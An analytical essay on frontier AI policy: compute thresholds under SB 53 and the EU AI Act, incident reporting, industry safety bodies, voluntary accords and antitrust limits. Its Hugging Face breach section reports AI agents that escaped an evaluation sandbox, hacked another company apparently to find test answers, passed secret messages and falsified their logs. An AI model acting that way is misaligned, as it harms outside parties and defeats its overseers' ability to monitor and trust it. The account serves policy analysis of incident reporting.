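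California's SB 53 doesn't mention generated training data, while the preamble to the EU's AI Act expressly counts the computing used to produce it. A model's total could therefore be higher under the EU law than under California's. The EU threshold is also ten times lower, so the EU law probably covers many of the Claude models that California's doesn't. Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure, because "fewer than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, or 9 × 10^24, which is below it.

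Some duties under SB 53 apply to the company and others to particular models. Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. Kaplan's word "most" allows for that possibility, and a commenter on the forum post guessed that the largest Claude models exceed the threshold. If so, Anthropic still has to publish a framework, but the framework only has to cover its frontier models. The requirements for model reports and incident reporting are also limited to those models. The statute encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

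| Duty under SB 53, for a covered company | Applies to its models below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No |
| Publish a report with each new model | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, only encouraged |
| Protect employees who report catastrophic risks | Yes |

The last row differs because the whistleblower chapter refers to "foundation models", a term with no compute threshold. Legislators could close much of the gap by using that term for incident reports from companies that are already covered. They might not want to use it for the model reports, since a large company may release many minor models.

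Anthropic has suggested lowering the compute threshold instead. It supported 10^26 training operations as a starting point when California passed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though only Anthropic can check his claim.

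A lower threshold would soon become outdated too, because a tenfold cut offsets only about 1.3 years of algorithmic progress at the recent pace. It would also cover more and more companies as chips get cheaper. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made this objection in October to a federal bill with a 10^25 threshold that he attributed to Anthropic. He warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A law that relies on compute alone does carry this risk, but adding a revenue or spending test would protect most startups.

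OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but scored 137 on an index of capabilities, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model. Kaplan preferred to combine several checks, including tests of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the company.

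A regulator would learn more from those checks than from a compute figure, but most of them only produce results once the model exists. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, so compute may still be useful as an early warning, as long as falling below the threshold doesn't excuse an obviously powerful model. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, including the compute threshold, though only the legislature can change them.

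### Models that anyone can download

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, close a customer's account and withdraw the model. It loses all these abilities if it publishes the model's weights.

Under SB 53, publishing a frontier model's weights counts as releasing the model, so the developer must publish its report by then. But the developer has to report an incident only after discovering it, and it may never learn what other people do with their copies. Those people are unlikely to count as frontier developers themselves, because the definition covers only those who have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations of their own. Removing a model's safety training takes a tiny fraction of that. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the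 original training compute.

In the c × d × (1 − s) model, open weights lower c, the share of harmful activity that passes through the developer. They also raise s, because customers whom one company turns away can download another company's model. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane says open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has an interest in making open ones sound dangerous. But if he is right, controls on closed models can delay a determined criminal only by months.

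As written, the state laws also apply to foreign developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they cover any major developer whose models people in those states can use. But the Illinois attorney general would have trouble collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou with no American offices, and couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded.

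A regulator should weigh this against the benefits of open models. LawAI notes that they can keep power from concentrating in a few companies, even though they make enforcement harder. The best time for the law to intervene is just before a model is published, when the developer can still test what it could do if someone stripped out its safeguards. After that, governments have to rely on laws about how models are used and on other chokepoints, such as DNA suppliers.

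### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

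Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It was the first to announce the breach, on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its own part some days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published a more detailed account in late August. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack, and that agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs.

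California's safety law played no part in any of these disclosures. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
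- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

No one died or was injured, and nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion, so three of the four clauses clearly don't apply. The deception clause may apply, because agents that falsify their logs are arguably deceiving their developer. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, although KQED writes that the exclusion covers it. The state could still reply that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is largely a matter of judgement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation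 into the hack.

McCandlish's explanation was that the incident fell outside the law because of the 10^26 compute threshold. That may also be true, since a model below the threshold would trigger no duty to report. But Snow's office gave a different reason, telling Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. If the harm wasn't severe enough to require a report, lowering the threshold would have made no difference.

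OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The brief gives no details of what the company told them. The Code of Practice treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable even if nobody is hurt, and gives developers five days to send a first report. Later reports should explain what happened, what harm it caused and why. The European system therefore did better than California's at getting information to a regulator. But GovAI points out that it doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

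The outside inquiry depended on OpenAI's permission. The company let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The National Transportation Safety Board would not accept such terms from an airline. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information.

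Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits. Newsom vetoed it partly because a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed, kept the same compute threshold, so that objection also applies to it.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

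GovAI's brief asks governments to make these changes:

1. Require developers to report near misses as well as actual harm.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish which AI agent did something and who was responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
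6. Try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these address something that went wrong in July. Hugging Face knew it was under attack before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, which is a problem of attribution. The falsified logs show why rules on keeping data matter, and why developers should store some records where their agents can't alter them. An independent investigator could have asked what OpenAI knew in May.

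Critics of broad mandates worry that regulators would miss important reports because they would receive so many. Companies afraid of a fine might report every odd result, with little explanation, and leave regulators to sort them out. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, prefers voluntary channels for near misses. Experience in other industries gives the critics some support. Users of the US government's automated system for sharing cyber threats complained that most warnings came with too little context to act on. The Federal Aviation Administration had years of data on close encounters near Washington and still failed to move the helicopter route.

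Reports are easier to manage in AI because there are so few developers. If a broad rule produced 20,000 reports a year and each took an analyst half an hour, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. By contrast, the coming federal rule on cyber incidents would cover hundreds of thousands of organisations, and NASA already handles more than 100,000 aviation reports a year. A state could afford the analysts, but finding people who understand the reports would be harder because AI companies pay them so well.

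The definition of a single event would also matter. If each agent in the Hugging Face attack counted separately, one failure would generate 700 reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused harm as a near miss. That definition is sensible for research but far too broad for a legal duty to report, because models in training try things they shouldn't all the time, and many of those attempts could have caused harm in other circumstances.

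A narrower duty would provide most of the benefit. The law could require developers to report promptly whenever a model escapes the environment meant to contain it, enters someone else's system without permission, or tampers with the records its developer uses to monitor it. Developers could report lesser events voluntarily, under a safe harbour. The duty would have covered the Hugging Face breach, which met all three tests, but not a model that looked for a way out and failed. Some useful warnings would go unreported, especially from companies that saw no benefit in volunteering them.

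GovAI's second recommendation should add few reports if the law keeps a high threshold for severity. California already asks developers to say whether an incident involved internal use. Governments seem most likely to neglect the seventh recommendation. SB 53 provides for an annual, anonymised public report on incidents from 2027. That may help legislators, but a developer whose models share the weakness behind an incident needs to hear about it within days. Like NASA's programme, the safe harbour would have to exclude deliberate violations, such as knowingly running a dangerous test without proper containment.

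### Singapore's proposal for an international pilot

A warning filed with California's government doesn't automatically reach officials in the EU or Singapore. On October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries and organisations start a small pilot to share reports of AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, hosted by Finland and Norway. Like others before him, he cited aviation as a model.

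Wong wants participants to agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. He prefers this to designing an elaborate international organisation first, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Common categories would help because reporting thresholds differ, and an event that OpenAI reported to the EU fell below California's. Common categories would also let analysts see whether the same failure had occurred in several countries.

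Wong also wants to hear from governments and businesses that use frontier models, as well as from developers. Most of what governments know about the safety of these models comes from the companies that make them, but users also run into serious failures and near misses. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that such cases can reveal "significant risks" even when they cause no harm. Users can report a problem that a developer has missed or would prefer to keep quiet, as Hugging Face did. But they usually can't see what happened inside the model, so the pilot would still need developers to explain the causes.

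A small group could start quickly and build trust, but it couldn't compel developers to answer its questions. It would be most useful if the leading developers' home countries took part, above all the United States and China. Without them, participants could still compare what their own hospitals, banks and ministries had seen. A country that uses AI but doesn't build frontier models has few other ways to find out whether a failure at home is part of a wider pattern.

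## Industry bodies for frontier AI

Six leading AI developers already have a private channel for warning one another about dangers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, defined in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

| Kind of information | Examples |
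|---|---|
| Flaws in models | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), or corrupted training data |
| Threats to models | People who may try to steal or manipulate a model, and the methods they use |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help to make biological weapons, attack computer systems or act on its own |

Jailbreaks are good candidates for sharing because they often work on more than one model. Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that text designed to defeat the safeguards of open-weight models often worked on ChatGPT and other closed models. A company that discovers a jailbreak can therefore expect its competitors to be vulnerable, and it loses little by telling them. The competitors can then try the prompt on their own models and train those models to refuse it.

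Information about capabilities is more awkward to share, because a company that warns its rivals about an unreleased model's hacking capabilities also reveals how far it has got. The agreement therefore limits how recipients may use what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, such as detecting attacks, testing models, planning for incidents and improving safeguards. For instance, a company may use a warning to create training examples that close a known safety gap, but not to make its model better at coding. These limits must be hard to enforce, since engineers can't forget what they have heard about a rival's model.

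### What the Forum reports, and what nobody can check

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information on security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the shared information to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions that could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning an attack.

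This is plausible, but the Forum gives no figures and describes no cases. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings the members exchanged, whether all six contributed, or how quickly anyone fixed a flaw. Published figures showed that few organisations supplied anything to the US government's automated system for cyber threats. A body with six members should notice a free rider sooner, but the public would never hear of it. The Forum could publish a few yearly totals without exposing any flaw, much as NASA publishes monthly counts of aviation reports.

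The summer of 2026 would have been a good test of the agreement, which covers models that can act on their own. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems, and Meta also disclosed an incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. All three companies belong to the Forum, but nobody outside knows whether the first to notice the problem warned the others. The incidents may have happened too close together for a warning to help, or the companies may have treated them as private embarrassments, as one airline treated its near miss before TWA Flight 514.

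Members reportedly also used the Forum in 2026 to counter distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. A company that closes a copier's accounts can warn the others, so that the copier can't simply move to another developer. But every member that sells access to a closed model gains commercially from stopping distillation, so their cooperation is little evidence of how candid they are about their own failures. Safety and business interests are also hard to separate here, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and may also be cheaper.

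In May 2026 the Forum was still preparing to try sharing information with other frontier developers and to work out what it could share with governments.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a Standards Authority

The Forum doesn't inspect its members or punish them. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would carry out inspections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that developers would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

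Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects*, a hostile newsletter article, quotes more of the plan. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry. The board would consist of independent experts and open-source representatives, not the companies' executives. It would decide which models counted as "Frontier-class" and keep updating the threshold, which would avoid the problem California has with a compute threshold fixed by statute. The body would consult the developers on its first tests and eventually write others that they had not seen. Hassabis set no date for the later tests, which matter more because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them.

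Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The proposal stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

On September 15 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, with no government oversight. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before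 release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

The Authority does not appear to have opened by early December. OpenAI's own statement described only work in progress, so accounts that treat the Authority as an existing regulator are premature.

An industry body's most useful job might turn out to be certifying auditors. Illinois's compulsory audits start in 2028, and there is no settled view of what a competent audit of an AI company involves. But if an industry body certified the auditors, the companies would be choosing who is qualified to judge them. New California laws instead create a process for validating AI auditors.

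### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, but it is much closer to a government regulator than that description suggests.

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. When FINRA wants a new rule, it files a draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's securities regulator. The SEC publishes the draft for comment and has to approve most rules before they take effect. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the industry. Anyone it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

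| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion, bans on individuals | Not set out |
| Government agency above it | SEC approves rules, hears appeals and inspects FINRA | None |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Not set out, though Hassabis had proposed independent experts |

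The power to suspend or expel members probably matters more than the power to fine them. According to Tech Trenches, FINRA collected $66 million in fines in 2024. Suppose that skipping a 30-day test would earn a developer $500 million in extra sales. A fine equal to FINRA's total for that year would not deter the developer, but losing the American market would. Hassabis's original plan could eventually have led to exclusion from that market. A private body can't impose this penalty, because if a company refuses to join, only the state can stop it from selling its model.

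The law also requires government supervision of an industry body that firms must join. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private organisation to put a firm out of business on its own authority.

Despite these powers, FINRA's record is mixed. Its own review in 2009 found that its examiners had missed warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme. Tech Trenches also cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. Tuch found only 18 sanctioned investment bankers, none of them punished for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering, and called this part of self-regulation a failure. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's larger fraud despite repeated tips. Adding a second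 regulator does not guarantee that fraud will be caught, but it gives investors and journalists a public official to hold responsible.

### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

The White House chose something lighter than a FINRA for AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

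1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

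Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The memberships of the three American efforts therefore overlap only partly.

| Company | Forum agreement | Planning the Standards Authority | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
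| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, SpaceX (which includes xAI) | No | No | Yes |

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
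| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Dates make the promises easier to check, since a journalist can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But a company could meet that deadline just by signing a contract, because the audit itself has no completion date. Companies are also due to appoint auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first there may be few agreed standards to audit against. The promise about the board is weaker, because the companies say only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the statement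 quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The chemical industry's experience supports his objection, since outside audits there measured companies against their own goals and made no discernible difference.

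The task force has no statutory authority, so it can't punish a company that misses a date (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer told its customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. But that would do nothing about a developer that was honest about having weak controls.

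Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would include many of the accord's principles. The task force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on October 4, or by about the start of February 2027.

Governments are more directly involved in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could be valuable to governments outside the United States, such as Canada's, which otherwise depend on what companies choose to publish. But the United States,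 China, Google and Meta did not sign, so OpenAI would still need the Forum to warn Google of a dangerous failure.

### The case for an INPO for AI

David Victor, a professor at the University of California San Diego, argues in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies should copy the nuclear power industry instead of finance. He recommends an AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and its peer reviews. He sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows the organization well but may be biased in its favor.

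Victor argues that regulation has two separate functions. One is to learn about new risks and spread the knowledge, and the other is to set binding rules and punish those who break them. INPO does the first, and he thinks that when AI executives call for regulation, they mostly mean something similar. Separating the two is useful in AI, where nobody yet knows which rules would work, because reviewers can tell a company that its containment looks weak without first proving that it broke a rule. A review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none, and the best experts work in the industry.

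He also thinks it will help that a few companies develop most frontier models. An institute could start with the large companies operating in the United States and expand later. Starting later would be harder, because more companies and countries will have reached the frontier. Simpson and colleagues view industry consortia favourably, which gives his proposal some support.

Victor acknowledges that AI companies won't want to lend out their best engineers or let reviewers carry away trade secrets. He proposes hiring permanent, well-paid reviewers from among the many engineers who worry about keeping AI under control. This would reduce the risk of leaks but lose one benefit of INPO's system, in which borrowed experts can take what they learn back to their own plants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested placing "embedded evaluators" inside companies. Victor sees this as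 similar to what INPO does, but without the independence.

The biggest obstacle may be the lack of a credible threat of government intervention. Victor writes that companies in other industries regulate themselves partly because they fear the state will otherwise step in, and that the American government seems to have lost the ability to do so credibly in AI. This weakens his proposal more than he acknowledges. INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom worked only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut the plant, and INPO can also rely on the utilities' shared insurer and their liability for one another's accidents. AI developers have none of these arrangements. They share a reputation, but a company that cuts corners on safety may win customers from the others long before any accident.

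An AI institute would therefore need another way to pressure a stubborn member. Large customers, including the federal government, could refuse to buy from developers that had not passed a review. Cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to those developers, although Amazon, Microsoft and Google would then be judging their own competitors. Without such pressure, the institute would probably resemble the chemical industry's programme more than INPO. It could still be useful for spreading knowledge, as long as nobody treated membership as proof of safety.

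### Who writes the tests, and who pays

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, are more open to the FINRA model. Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the government's standards agency, NIST. They think a body reporting to the SEC could be a reasonable answer if several questions are settled first.

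One problem is that developers who paid for their own evaluations would create a conflict of interest. The same conflict existed before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with excellent ratings turned out to be nearly worthless. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose splitting the work into three parts with separate funding. A group with no industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Evaluation would be separate from both.

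This seems better than Hassabis's version, in which developers pay for most of the body and help to write its first tests. The industry would still have some influence, because the specification writers would need to learn from people who build the models. Developers also now decide who may examine an unreleased model, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, so even an independent evaluator would see only what the developer chose to show unless it had guaranteed access.

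An industry body that succeeded in getting early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and some of its findings might be dangerous to publish. If intelligence agencies controlled the findings, foreign governments and the public would have less reason to trust what the body reported. Even without that control, Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Europe and Asia to be wary of an American body funded by American companies.

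Testing may be the hardest part of certifying models. An aircraft has to match its approved design, but a developer may change a model or its safeguards soon after the test. Models also become too capable for standard tests to measure well, and evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. So a certificate issued at release could be out of date within weeks, and the industry body would need to keep testing models already in use.

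Other critics don't think better design is enough. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, is concerned with how to make developers' decisions serve the public interest. In 2024, he and Blair Levin had warned in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* that without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, some companies would cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences. For example, five developers might each be willing to accept a month of testing if the others did too. If one refuses, it can release its model a month earlier, and the other four have to choose between losing customers and dropping the tests. A voluntary body can criticise the developer that refused but can't stop the early release.

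Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, arguing that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, goes further in *Slippery slop*. She points to Meta's efforts to govern itself from about 2018, which seemed designed to forestall government scrutiny while the company concealed evidence of harm to children and teenagers. She wants officials to use existing laws on negligence, defective products and consumer protection against AI companies now, and she wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and breaking up the largest companies.

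The history of other industries doesn't settle whether self-regulation delays legislation. The nuclear and offshore oil industries created their safety bodies around the time the government tightened its own rules. AI companies went ahead with theirs after the White House failed to agree on a regulator, which makes Khan's suspicion more reasonable.

### Antitrust limits on cooperation

Safety cooperation among competitors can also harm their customers. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive alone is not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Ten years later, the Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with new members, who then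 voted to keep plastic conduit out of a fire safety code. An AI standards body could similarly misuse its position, for example by writing tests that open-weight developers would fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak doesn't reduce what anyone sells. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the 2015 cybersecurity law explicitly protected some of this sharing. Common tests carry more risk if they exclude a rival. An agreement to delay new models carries the most risk, because the companies would stop competing to release better products and customers would have to wait longer for them.

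On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, because a company may decide by itself to slow down, and its chief executive may say publicly that others should do the same.

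Eleven days later, all four companies agreed to the Joint Commitment and its regular meetings on standards. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns of their own. The FTC chairman's attendance offers the companies limited protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval does not make an illegal agreement lawful. Private plaintiffs who win can also collect three times their losses.

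Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one, though the two may have had different work in mind. Since 2025, the Forum's members have shared information about flaws and threats without a waiver, using legal procedures the Forum designed for the purpose. That supports Altman on information sharing, but it doesn't show that competitors could lawfully agree to hold back their models until all had passed the same test.

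Khan says Amodei is requesting an antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate on slowing down, and she opposes it as part of a plan to let them police themselves. Her worry is reasonable, since companies that are allowed to discuss when to release their models could also use those talks to protect their profits. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

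Guidance would be quicker than legislation and would probably be enough for sharing warnings and developing tests. The Justice Department can also review a specific plan and say whether it intends to challenge it. Customers could still sue after either step, and an agreement to delay models would remain risky without an act of Congress.

The government could avoid much of the antitrust problem by requiring the tests, because companies don't need to agree with one another to do what the law requires. FINRA has some protection because the SEC supervises its rules, and courts have held that antitrust law does not apply where it would clearly conflict with that supervision. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up the chance of similar protection when they decided to go ahead without federal oversight.
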